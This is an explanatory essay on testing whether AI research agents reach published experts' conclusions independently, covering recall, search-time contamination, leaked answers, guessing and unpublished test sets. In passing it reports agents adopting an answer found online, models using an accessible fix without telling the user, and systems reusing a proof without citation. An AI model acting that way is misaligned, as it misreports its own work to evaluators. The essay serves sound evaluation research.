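# Verifying that an AI research agent reached an expert's conclusion independently

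## What it means for an agent to reach a conclusion independently

An AI research agent is a language model that plans research, runs code, uses tools and reports a conclusion after many steps. One way to test such an agent is to give it the data or the question behind an expert analysis, meaning a finished piece of human research, and compare their conclusions. Suppose an economist's published study finds that job-training vouchers raised earnings by 0.14 standard deviations (the standard deviation, or SD, measures how widely earnings vary from person to person). A colleague gives an agent the economist's survey data and asks how the vouchers affected earnings, and the agent also reports an increase of 0.14 SD.

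The agent's match with the economist's result is good evidence that the agent can do an economist's work, or that a second analyst has confirmed the voucher finding, only if the agent reached its conclusion independently. A conclusion is independent if it depended on the data the agent received and not on access to the economist's answer. The matching number alone can't establish this. The economist's paper has been on the web for three years, the agent may have had a browser, and 0.14 is an ordinary figure for a training programme, so the agent could have found the answer or guessed it.

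### What an agent is, and when information gets into it

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, describe an agent's run as a cycle. The model reasons about what to do next, takes an action such as a web search, and reasons again with the resulting observation added, until it gives an answer. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent of this kind to work out what individual parts of a language model do. In each round it read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per part. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) did much longer jobs, in which they reviewed literature, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. According to *RECLAIM* (2026), researchers at Anthropic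 and OpenAI increasingly hand experiments over to agents but still decide for themselves which results to believe, and independence starts to matter in practice when they make that decision.

An agent can get information during training and later, when someone runs it. Anthropic (2026), in its Transparency Hub, describes pretraining on large datasets, which gives the model its command of language, followed by post-training, which shapes its behaviour. Training sets the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, and anything the model retains of the economist's paper is in those weights. The weights normally stay fixed when someone runs the model, so new information has to come through the prompt, files or tools. Cutting off the browser therefore doesn't remove what the model learned from the paper in training, and a model whose training ended before the paper appeared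 can still look it up if it has a browser.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, its training data contain little or nothing. The date is approximate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) defines a "reliable" cutoff as the date up to which the model's knowledge is fullest, and lists the end of the training data separately because the two can differ. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable cutoff of February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of its training data, so the data could well include a paper from that spring. Asking the model for its cutoff doesn't help much either. In the comparison in *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 gave its own cutoff as April 2024, nine months before the date its developer gave.

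### Reproduction and replication

Giving the agent the economist's survey is a test of *reproduction*, which means recovering a reported result from the original data. Running the voucher programme again in another city would be *replication*, which tests whether a finding holds in new data or new experiments. Different fields use the two words in contradictory ways, as *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (National Academies, 2019) observes. Its own definition of reproducibility is narrower than the one used here because it also requires the original code. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider scheme, in which a reproducer may rerun the original code, rebuild the analysis from the paper's description, or try reasonable alternative methods on the same data. An agent that reruns the economist's code gets 0.14 simply by executing the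 economist's analysis, so the more interesting tests are those where the agent has to build the analysis itself.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two coding agents could recover 72 coefficients from a published study of immigration and public support for social policy. With the original code, both agents matched the figures exactly. With only the methods description, they matched the odds ratio, its z-score and its significance marker together about 1% of the time or less, although they got the sign and significance right for 69% and 78% of the coefficients. Much of the gap came from choices the published study did not document, such as how to treat the value 999,996, which meant "no answer" in a household-income variable. Defensible readings of such choices changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents.

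Matching one coefficient to two decimals is easier than that, and the strongest agents in the experiment by Kohler and colleagues reproduced more than 40% of coefficients exactly or almost exactly from detailed descriptions of the methods. Still, if nobody told the agent in the voucher case how the economist had built the sample, a perfect match is a reason to examine the run more closely.

### How the answer can arrive without the work

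If the economist's paper was among the model's training texts, the agent can produce all or part of the 0.14 figure from the model's weights instead of deriving it from the data. This is *recall*, and it remains possible even when the agent never says it recognises the task and makes mistakes. For example, one of the expert analyses that Haklay and colleagues used explains how the small language model GPT-2 works out that a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John hands someone a drink should end with "Mary". When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.1 (the model inside their agent) listed the components from the published analysis and the job of each without running any experiments. Yet during the runs, the agent never said it recognised the task, mostly used different terms from the paper's, and made errors in its reproduction.

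An agent can also recall parts of a method. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), agents rebuilt biological AI tools from papers, and a judge model flagged 24 of 72 runs for possibly recalled details that were in none of the supplied materials. It considered 7 of the 24 clear cases, and 17 of the 24 involved a single tool.

*Retrieval* happens while the agent is running. For example, the agent searches for the voucher programme to learn how the survey coded earnings, and the search engine returns the economist's abstract. Wang and colleagues call this search-time contamination, where contamination means that the answer to a test reaches the system being tested. They grade it by severity, from a search that finds only a link to the test's source, to one that finds the text around the question, to one that finds a page with both the question and the answer. In one of their runs, an agent called Tongyi Deep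 Research found the answer to a medical question on the study-help site Chegg, dropped its earlier reasoning and adopted that answer. Retrieval can also happen without the web. Anthropic tests its models on programming tasks where the fix is already accessible from the computer, for example in a newer version of the software, and measures how often the model uses it without telling the user.

Sometimes the person running the test gives the agent the answer. The folder with the voucher survey might also contain the paper itself, an old log of regression output, or a notes file that mentions "the 0.14 effect". In early versions of their system, Kohler and colleagues let agents see the original results, and the agents often copied them. The team responded by masking, which means removing the reported results from what the agent receives.

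The wording of the task can also reveal the expert's conclusion. Asking "How much did the vouchers raise earnings?" instead of "What did the vouchers do to earnings?" gives away the sign of the effect. Alizadeh and colleagues steered agents more bluntly, telling them to choose, among defensible approaches, the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's verdicts then favoured the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20, while its regression estimates hardly changed. For the other agent, Codex, favourable verdicts rose only from 3 to 5.

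Evidence on milder hints is mixed. When the same team told the agents that they believed immigration weakens support for social policy, their estimates stayed about the same and their verdicts shifted no more than chance could explain. But in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with pro- and anti-immigration personas differed by 5.7 in their average z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) on a closely related question, compared with 0.6 for human researchers with opposing views. Differences in the prompts may explain the conflict, though that is a guess.

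The agent may also guess well. Training programmes often help a little, so a model that knows the literature could answer "about 0.1" without opening the file. Such an *informed guess* involves no leak. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models only the public descriptions that economists file when they plan a study, with no data and no search. The forecasts were scored against results released after the models' cutoffs. GPT-6 Astra's median error over 862 forecasts was 0.053 SD. Part of that accuracy comes from most effects being small. A forecaster who always predicted the average effect from the other papers would have had a median error of 0.082 SD.

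The direction of an effect is even easier to guess. Always answering "positive" would get the sign right for 68% of the coefficients that Kohler and colleagues examined. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues found in *AI Forecasting* that predictions by GPT-4, now an old model, correlated at 0.85 with the real effects in survey experiments. So if the agent had reported only that the vouchers had a small positive effect, its agreement with the economist would be very weak evidence of independence. Guessing exactly 0.14 would take luck, so the other routes are more plausible explanations for that match. Guessing works much less well in the natural sciences, where the models in *SciPredict* (2026) correctly predicted 14 to 26% of experimental outcomes and human experts about 20%.

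### Independent of what?

Two people who argue about whether an agent "really" did the work may have different things in mind, because independence comes in different strengths.

Independence from the expert's *conclusion* is the least demanding kind. The agent may read everything about the economist's sample and regressions, as long as it never sees the result and derives its answer from the data. Kohler and colleagues designed their test on 48 social-science papers this way. Their agents matched the sign of 78 to 91% of the coefficients they produced, clearly better than the 68% from always guessing "positive".

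An agent that follows the economist's method also repeats the economist's mistakes. If the economist dropped everyone who left the survey early, and those were the people the vouchers hadn't helped, the agent will drop them too and arrive at the same inflated figure. Independence from the expert's *method* means that the agent chooses its own sample, variables and model. Agreement is then stronger evidence for the finding, but harder to score, because good analysts disagree. In the human study that Alizadeh and colleagues used as their baseline, 73 teams analysed identical data on immigration and social policy and got effects ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. AI analysts in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also reached different but defensible conclusions from the same data.

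Agents seem capable of this sort of independence. Alizadeh and colleagues compared agents' statistical models with humans' and with each other's, in roughly 857,000 pairings. They found no pair that agreed on all 174 coded decisions, yet the agents' estimates mostly stayed close to the human ones. An agent that picked its own method and reported 0.11 might confirm the voucher study better than one that reported 0.14.

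Independence from the field's *general knowledge* would be stronger still, but no agent can have it. The model learned English, regression and what earnings are from the same training as everything else it knows, and there is no way to remove the economics while keeping its ability to do the analysis. Removing it would also make the analysis worse. The economist had read other studies of training programmes before starting this one, and that reading is part of why the analysis is good. An analyst who knew nothing about surveys might mistake the survey code 999,996 for an income. Someone with no sense of plausible effect sizes would not suspect a bug on seeing an effect of 4 SD. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, similarly argues that relying on prior knowledge is not always a defect, but that the person who delegated the task may not know which beliefs the agent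 brought to it.

There is no sharp boundary between the expert's conclusion and general knowledge, though. Once a result is famous, everyone in the field knows it, and it isn't obvious that any analyst, human or machine, could then work it out independently of the published answer.

### Correct and independent are different properties

Whether an agent reached a conclusion independently is a separate question from whether the conclusion is correct. An agent that copies 0.14 from the abstract is right if the economist was right. An agent can also analyse its evidence at length, with no published answer to copy, and still be wrong. Yang constructed medical datasets in which an exposure raised the rate of throat cancer, and gave agents identical numbers with the exposure labelled as alcohol in some runs and as COVID-19 vaccination in others. The model GLM-5.2 concluded that the exposure was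 harmful in 100% of the alcohol runs and 12% of the vaccination runs.

The agents in these runs fitted regressions and compared them, but some then preferred an analysis that adjusted for follow-up visits or medication use. Both came after the exposure, so adjusting for them masked part of its effect. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred such an analysis in 6% of the alcohol runs and 66% of the vaccination runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

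The expert can be wrong too. The immigration study that Alizadeh and colleagues used contains a coefficient printed with two significance stars where its z-score warrants only one, so every correct reproduction fails to match it. Earlier researchers had described a component as attending to the previous word or word-piece, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 pieces of text, the previous one received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An evaluator who only counts matches would mark an agent down for getting either of these right and give full credit for the copied 0.14.

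To tell these cases apart, an evaluator first chooses an analysis the model cannot have seen and tests what the model can recall or guess without the data. The evaluator then controls and records what the agent reads, changes the data to see whether the conclusion changes too, and examines the agent's reasoning and code. The evaluator can also have the agent forecast results that do not yet exist, so there is nothing to copy. Finally, the evaluator combines the checks into a verdict.

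## Choosing analyses the model cannot have seen

The voucher study would be a poor target for a test of independence, because an agent could recall the published paper or look it up. A better target would be an analysis published after the model's knowledge cutoff, or an unpublished one that a researcher agrees to share.

Many papers are published after the model's training cutoff. The evaluator doesn't need permission to use them, peer reviewers have often examined their conclusions, and other people can check the grading. But a recent date only prevents the model from recalling a paper from training. The agent could still find the paper online, so the evaluator also has to control its searches. The papers also become less useful over time, because those that are new to this year's models may be in the training data of next year's.

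An unpublished analysis protects against retrieval as well, provided that nobody has put any part of it online. It is much harder to get, because a researcher has to hand over finished work before publishing it, and the evaluator has to find someone to check it, since no journal has. If the evaluator publishes the answer with the test, the analysis can be used only once.

### Why the cutoff is not a clean line

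Findings usually become public before the paper's official publication date. By the time a journal prints the voucher study, the economist has probably presented it at seminars and posted a working paper. The same happens in machine learning. One study used in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a NeurIPS 2026 submission, was public by August, months before the conference. An evaluator who went by the conference date would think the study came out months later than it did.

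The data may have been online even longer, with a codebook and perhaps someone else's regressions. The evaluator therefore needs to find the earliest public trace of the result by searching for working papers, slides, theses, code, study registrations and other analyses of the same data.

The model's cutoff date is just as imprecise. A "reliable" cutoff can fall months before the training data ends, and a developer can add newer text in post-training. It is safer to count from the end of the training data, leave a margin of some months, and record the exact model version.

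*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) relied on dates in this way, though the team claimed only that its papers came out "likely after" the cutoffs of widely used models. Automated filters reduced 1,387 papers from 2025 conferences to 90 by removing those without public code or data and those that needed too much computing power. The team then picked five by hand. From each paper's code they deleted the new method but kept the datasets, the scoring scripts and the older methods it was meant to beat. The agent had to invent its own method. The team put the deleted method back to confirm that it still produced roughly the published scores, and checked by hand that the version given to the agent contained no hint of the deleted method.

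An agent running GPT-5 improved on the older methods in 1 of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the paper's own method. On average, it completed about a quarter of the sub-tasks. The low success rate is weak evidence against contamination, since an agent that remembered all five methods should have done better, though it could also have remembered a method and failed to get it to run. *ResearchGym* scores the performance of the agent's method, not its resemblance to the paper's, so a high score wouldn't show that the agent had reached the experts' conclusion.

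Garikaparthi and colleagues also tried Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. Both models are newer than GPT-5, so their training data may include papers that GPT-5 couldn't have seen. The evaluator has to check the dates again for every model.

### Comparing scores on older and newer papers

If the dates are uncertain, the scores may reveal contamination. A model that scores much higher on papers from before its training cutoff than on later ones may have memorized the earlier ones.

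*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison with agents that tried to rediscover published findings, mostly about how language models behave. Each agent received a research question and the datasets, but not the original paper's experimental design or conclusion. One question was how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in a long text. The published answer is a U-shape, with accuracy highest when the information is at the start or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

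A grading model split the agent's conclusion and the paper's findings into individual claims and matched them. The strongest agent scored below 50 on F1, a 0-to-100 score that combines the share of the agent's claims that were correct with the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. The team compared scores by task difficulty and by model cutoff and found no strong evidence of systematic contamination.

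That does not show there was no contamination. Sorting the core set's 30 papers by both difficulty and date leaves only a few in each group, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. An average can also hide individual leaks. The U-shape, for example, is one of the better-known results about language models, and it would be surprising if a recent model's training data didn't include it.

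A gap between older and newer papers would also be hard to interpret. Suppose a model matches the expert's conclusion on 60% of the papers from before its cutoff and 45% of those from after it. Memory might explain the difference, or the newer papers may be harder, because researchers tend to answer easier questions first and recent work often uses software and methods that the model has read less about. If the newer papers were easier, the comparison could hide contamination.

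Testing two models with different cutoffs helps separate the two explanations. Suppose the older model's training data end in December 2024 and the newer model's in December 2025. The evaluator runs both models, without web access, on papers from 2024 and papers from 2025, and counts how often each model matches the expert.

| Papers | Newer model | Older model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2024 (both models could have seen them) | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
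| From 2025 (only the newer model could have seen them) | 58% | 36% | 22 points |

Both models had the same opportunity to memorise the answers to the 2024 papers, so the newer model's 10-point lead on them reflects its greater ability. On the 2025 papers, its lead grows to 22 points. Harder papers would lower both models' scores without changing the gap, so the extra 12 points estimate how much the newer model gained from possibly having seen the 2025 papers.

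An evaluator needs both models' scores to separate the effect of memory from the effect of harder papers. The newer model drops by only 2 points from 2024 to 2025, but this doesn't rule out memory, because it could have seen both sets of papers. The older model drops by 14 points, about 2 of which come from the harder papers, so an evaluator who looked at that model alone would wrongly attribute the whole drop to memory.

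The calculation assumes that harder papers lower both models' scores equally, but a more capable model might cope better with them. The evaluator can check by adding papers from 2026, which neither model could have seen. If the gap falls back to about 10 points, memory is the likely explanation for the 12-point excess. If it stays near 22, the newer model is probably better at this sort of paper.

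The comparison also needs many papers. With 50 in each group, the standard error of the excess would be about 14 points, which is larger than the 12-point excess. The evaluator would need roughly 270 papers per group for 12 points to equal two standard errors. Both figures treat the four scores as independent, but the two models will tend to succeed and fail on the same papers, so the real requirement is probably somewhat lower. *ResearchGym*, with five papers, and *FIRE-Bench*, with 30 in its core set, are much too small. Even a reliable 12-point excess is an average, so the evaluator can't use it to determine whether the model remembered any particular paper.

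### Shadow evaluations

An evaluator who uses unpublished work doesn't have to worry about publication dates. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues introduced what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not made public, and gave each question to an agent. They then asked researchers from the original teams to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

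One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a particular kind of model, one that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and for each question it had six days, $3,000 of credit for calls to the model, and extra computing power for experiments. It also had unrestricted access to the web, because the papers weren't online.

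The graders rejected both of the agent's papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6. In the detector project, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called that step "a huge leap".

Both graders said that the agent's early hypotheses resembled their own first approaches to the problem. This matters more for judging independence than the grades do. The agent had no access to either paper, so the papers can't have been the source of the resemblance.

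Much of the overlap probably came from the literature, which the agent and the researchers had both read. The question may also have contributed. The researchers tried not to hint at promising approaches, but in the brief for the personality project they asked specifically for methods that change the weights. In the brief for the detector project, they listed four features of the models and said that a detector that ignored them would waste useful information. Anyone who started from those briefs would end up with some of the same ideas.

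An agent's plan can closely resemble the expert's without any copying. To show that an agent copied, an evaluator needs more resemblance than an agent without access to the expert's work would produce, or resemblance in details that are unlikely to match by chance. Two analysts might both adjust the voucher results for age, but they are much less likely to both cut the sample at age 57, give a variable the same odd name, or make the same arithmetic mistake.

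The evidence from these shadow evaluations is thin. They covered two papers and five runs, including two pilots and a repeat of the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own approaches, and were co-authors of the study reporting the results. The agents' papers still seem to have been bad enough that blind reviewers would have rejected them. The remark about similar hypotheses is less reliable, because it rests on the graders' impressions and people readily see their own ideas in someone else's plan. A stricter version would give the same question to several human researchers, mix their plans with the agent's, and ask an outsider to rate how closely each resembled the original.

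### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has tested AI systems on unpublished mathematics three times in 2026, with ten problems each time. For the first batch, described in *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) chose questions that had come up in their own research. They had proved each answer in about five pages or less and had never posted the proofs or presented them in talks. In February they published the questions with encrypted copies of the answers, which committed them to those answers without letting anyone read them. They released the readable answers about a week later.

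Asking for proofs also makes guessing much less useful. Several of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, which a model could get right half the time by chance, but it can't produce a valid five-page proof by guessing.

Even with these precautions, parts of some answers turned out to be public. Martin Hairer, who contributed a question about a probability measure used in quantum field theory, had once posted a note on his homepage with a very short sketch of the proof. GPT-5.2 Pro quoted the note and wrongly described it as a detailed proof. The best AI answer to Tammy Kolda's question about a numerical method was correct and more efficient than her own. She then searched the web and found the main idea in an existing paper.

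Andrew Blumberg's question is a good example of resemblance without copying. The models' proofs and the unpublished proof by Blumberg and his collaborators both closely followed the outline of an earlier paper by two other mathematicians. Someone who compared the models' proofs only with the unpublished one might have suspected a leak.

The organisers could also have leaked the questions themselves, because they tried about 20 on commercial models before choosing ten. They switched off the setting that lets the companies train on chats, but Google still kept the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

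*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter procedure than the first batch. Contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI system unless the provider kept no copy of the conversation, an arrangement called zero data retention. The organisers then tried the candidate problems on several models under the same arrangement. They dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model's search found a reference from which the answer followed quickly. An evaluator can screen any unpublished analysis in the same way, to find leaks that its author doesn't know about. However, the organisers' screening left out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the systems they later tested, because it wasn't available with zero data retention.

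Before the test, each contributor also wrote a short statement about what was new in their argument, how it worked and how hard the problem was. The statement helps in judging how closely the AI's answer resembles the expert's argument, because it records what the expert considered the key idea before anyone had seen the AI's answer.

In the first batch, participants ran their own tests, and nobody verified how much people had assisted. One participant, OpenAI, reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it ran an internal model on all ten problems. In the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves, with no human help during the run. About 30 specialists graded the anonymised proofs. At least one of the four systems produced an acceptable proof for 7 of the 10 problems.

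One of the seven shows how an agent can be independent of an unpublished answer and still rely heavily on the expert's earlier work. In 2025, Richard Schwartz published a proof that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to be twisted and joined into a Möbius band, which settled a problem that had been open for almost 50 years. For First Proof, he restated the problem for a different kind of surface so that nobody could simply apply his published theorem. He expected that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, and that someone who didn't know it might need years.

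Three of the four systems solved the unpublished problem, all by translating Schwartz's published proof into the new setting. Several of the solutions reused his phrasing, his terminology and even his labels B, T, D and H, without citing him. The systems could fetch papers, so they might have read the proof during the run, or they might have recalled it from training. Either way, they did not discover the idea that had taken Schwartz about four years of intermittent work. An evaluator would need to say whether the test was about solving an unpublished problem or discovering such an idea.

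On three other problems, AI systems produced arguments that differed from the human ones. For one of these, a problem about equations with random noise, the new approach impressed the referees. A correct argument that differs from the expert's is strong evidence that the system did not rely on the expert's method, although it may have adapted the argument from someone else's paper.

The results of First Proof's third batch came out in October. *Third Batch* (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved 9 of the 10 problems for $1,888. ProofCouncil is an academic team's program that combines several commercial models. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved 7 for $36, and a system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, solved none. Referees now scored attribution separately from correctness, and they found adequate citations in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions.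 When a solution doesn't cite its sources, it is harder for a referee to tell which steps the system worked out and which it took from the literature.

An evaluator can also use problems that nobody has solved, so that there is no expert's answer to leak. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, and required a proof that the proof-checking program Lean would accept. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other systems solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that contamination can remain, because much of a solution may already be in the literature without anyone having put the pieces together. This design also requires a way to check the answer without relying on an expert's conclusion. Lean does this for proofs, but no program can confirm an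 empirical finding, such as that the vouchers raised earnings by 0.14 SD.

### Unpublished does not mean unseen

An analysis can be absent from the web and still have reached the company that built the model. Developers sometimes have access to private test material. Abouzaid and colleagues note that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, an earlier collection of several hundred unpublished problems, and has access to some of the problems and solutions. Researchers may also share their work with the company by pasting drafts, data and half-finished ideas into its chatbots and coding tools. In September 2026, two public disputes centered on this possibility.

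The first began when Anthropic announced that Claude agents had discovered a new enzyme system, which it called ARTs. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) describes the finding as an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses. Mario Rodriguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Claude's finding matched their work, as The Irish Times reported in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

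In a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden* (2026), Mestre said that his team had studied the enzymes for four years, had regularly used Anthropic's models for the past three, and had given them important unpublished findings. He did not claim to know that Anthropic had trained Claude on those findings, but he was worried that it might have and thought the possibility important to raise. He wanted to know whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or whether his team's work had partly led it there.

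Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its molecular biology team had no access to users' conversations. The first claim doesn't contradict Mestre, since his team hadn't published. The claim about training addresses his worry, but outsiders can't check it.

Mestre's team and Anthropic each hold some of the records that could settle the matter. The team has its conversations with Claude, which can't have been the source if the team never mentioned the features that Anthropic's agents reported. If it did mention them, the next step is to find out whether the text reached the model. That would take the team's account settings, Anthropic's records of what went into the training data for the version of Claude that made the discovery, and ideally a search of those data by an independent auditor. The auditor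 could look for the team's DNA sequences and any names that only the team used.

The transcripts of the discovery runs would also show what Anthropic's scientists asked for, which databases the agents searched, and when the pattern first came up. They would support Anthropic's account if the agents compared many viral genomes and gradually narrowed the search. The account would be less credible if the opening instructions, or an agent's first hypothesis, already pointed to the right enzymes for no stated reason.

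Anthropic could also rerun the search with a version of Claude trained before Mestre's team shared the relevant findings. If that version found the same system in the same genomes, it would show that the discovery didn't require the team's conversations. A failure would show little, because older models are also weaker.

The other dispute concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to a famous prize problem about them. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. A computer has checked the proof, so the disagreement is about where the method came from. As Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. Buckmaster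 had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the previous two months, and the company says that his prompts could not have influenced its model.

Buckmaster's complaint is mainly about people. If an employee hears that a method looks promising and tells the agents to try it, the idea reaches them however carefully the company has kept user data out of training. The most useful records would be OpenAI's instructions to the agents, a record of every later intervention, and dated internal messages showing when and why the staff chose the method. For the coding tool, an auditor would need the dates and content of Buckmaster's prompts, the company's records of what it did with them, and the date it last updated the model.

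Before testing a model on an unpublished analysis, an evaluator can ask the researchers which AI tools they used on the project, when they started using them, what privacy settings they chose, and who else has heard the result. If the researchers have discussed the conclusion with a chatbot made by the company whose model is under test, it is easier to choose a different analysis than to argue later about what the company did with the conversation.

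## Testing what the agent can recall or guess without the data

Even a carefully chosen analysis may be in the model's training data, and the voucher study very probably is, because it has been public for three years. Before providing any data, an evaluator can find out part of what the model can recall or guess by asking it the question without files, tools or search (a *closed-book probe*). If the model answers "0.14 SD", the agent's later match with the economist is weak evidence that it analysed the survey.

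### Running the probe

The evaluator should use separate prompts to test recall and guessing. The first prompt names the study, tells the model to report only what it remembers, and allows the answer "unknown". This detects knowledge that the model will report having. The second prompt describes the vouchers and the survey and requires a number, even if the model is unsure. This measures how often the model would be right without the data, whether from memory or from general knowledge, and the evaluator should compare that figure with the real test. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) also counts conclusions that a model recalls separately from answers that it derives without data.

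The recall prompt should ask for details that nobody could guess. A model that gives only the estimate, 0.14, may have been lucky, but one that also gives the sample size of 3,412 people and the standard error of 0.037 has almost certainly seen the paper or something that quotes it. The forced guess should have the same answer format as the real test. For example, *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether agents can find the earlier papers that inspired a new one. Its closed-book version gives the model the new paper's title and abstract, without tools, and asks it to name up to 30 earlier papers.

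One answer per study isn't enough, because a model's answers vary. If the model produces the remembered figure one time in five, asking once will miss it 80% of the time, and asking ten times will miss it 11% of the time. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) took ten samples for each paper it tested. Ten answers to each of three phrasings seems a sensible minimum, since the model may connect the figure with the paper's title but not with a description of the programme, or the other way round. However, each extra answer adds another chance of a lucky match, so the evaluator should look at the share of answers that match rather than whether any do.

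A high share can still come from guessing. If a model's default estimate is that training programmes raise earnings by about 0.1 SD, it will give that answer nearly every time, and 0.1 is within 0.05 of the economist's figure. One way to check for guessing is to ask the model the same question about a voucher programme that doesn't exist. If it answers 0.1 there too, its answer about the real programme was probably a guess.

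The evaluator should decide what counts as a match before seeing any answers, and use the same tolerance in the probe as in the real test. In *RECON* (2026), a test of memory and reasoning over long case files, three models attempted each of 1,604 questions without the files, with the same answering prompt, temperature (the setting for randomness) and retries as in the main test. The team flagged a question if at least two of the three models committed to the correct answer. Wrong answers and refusals both counted as failures.

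The main evaluation then used 1,414 questions, which the team kept because the three models had mostly failed them without the files. The models' low score on these questions without the files is therefore biased, as the team acknowledges. An evaluator who drops some analyses after a probe should collect fresh answers on the rest before quoting a guessing rate for them.

The probe also has to use the agent's exact model version, system prompt and reasoning settings. Models differ a lot in what they can answer without the data. On the astrophysics tasks in *ReplicationBench*, OpenAI's o3 was right about 8% of the time without the data and GPT-5 about 2%, so a probe of GPT-5 would have underestimated what o3 could answer.

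### How many matches luck would produce

Suppose an evaluator asks a model for the published effect in each of 180 studies. The effects are in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A guess counts as a match if it is within ±0.05 of the published effect. The published effects have a standard deviation of 0.4. The model has no information about any particular study, only rough information about how large effects tend to be, so its guesses have the same average and spread as the published effects.

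The error in each guess combines the spread of the guesses with the spread of the effects. Its variance is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, so its standard deviation is about 0.57. If both follow a normal distribution, the chance of a match is

P = 2Φ(0.05 / 0.57) − 1 ≈ 0.07,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. About 7% of the guesses match, or 13 of the 180, without any recall or analysis.

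A guesser can reduce the standard deviation of its error to 0.4 by always guessing the average effect, because its own guesses then add no spread. It can reduce the error further if it can tell from the descriptions which effects are likely to be large. If the best forecasts that can be made from the descriptions have a correlation of r with the true effects, their error has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √(1 − r²).

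| How the model guesses | SD of the error | Within ±0.05 | Within ±0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the right spread | 0.57 | 7% | 28% |
| Always the average effect | 0.40 | 10% | 38% |
| Forecasts that correlate 0.6 with the effects | 0.32 | 12% | 47% |
| Forecasts that correlate 0.8 with the effects | 0.24 | 17% | 60% |

A correlation of 0.8 is plausible, since GPT-4's predictions reached 0.85 on survey experiments. A tolerance of ±0.20 is therefore almost useless for detecting independent work, because a good forecaster could meet it in 60% of the studies without opening a file. The narrower tolerance is much better, but the forecaster would still meet it in one study in six.

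These figures assume a particular standard deviation and a normal distribution. Real effects often cluster near zero with a few very large ones, which makes most of them easier to guess. The evaluator can avoid both assumptions by pairing each of the model's forced guesses with the published effect from a different, randomly chosen study and counting the matches. Those matches come from luck, so the difference between their rate and the match rate for the correct studies shows how much the model's knowledge adds.

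### Comparing forced guesses with the real score

In *ReplicationBench*, agents tried to reproduce results from 20 published astrophysics papers. The team divided the papers into 111 tasks with numerical answers, mostly with help from the papers' authors. Some answers are practically impossible to guess, such as the number of stars in a catalogue that meet four criteria (864,268). The agents received the data and a version of each paper with the answers masked.

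To estimate how many answers the models could produce without doing the work, Ye and colleagues took away the tools for running code and required a best guess for every task. The models were right between 1.8% and 8.3% of the time. The team concluded that leakage was not a concern, but cautioned that the rate is not a strict upper limit on contamination.

Whether 8% is small depends on how well the same model did in the real test:

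| Model | Real test | Forced guesses without code | Real test with the answers left in the papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 5% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 4–5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19% | 8% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 2–3% | 16% |
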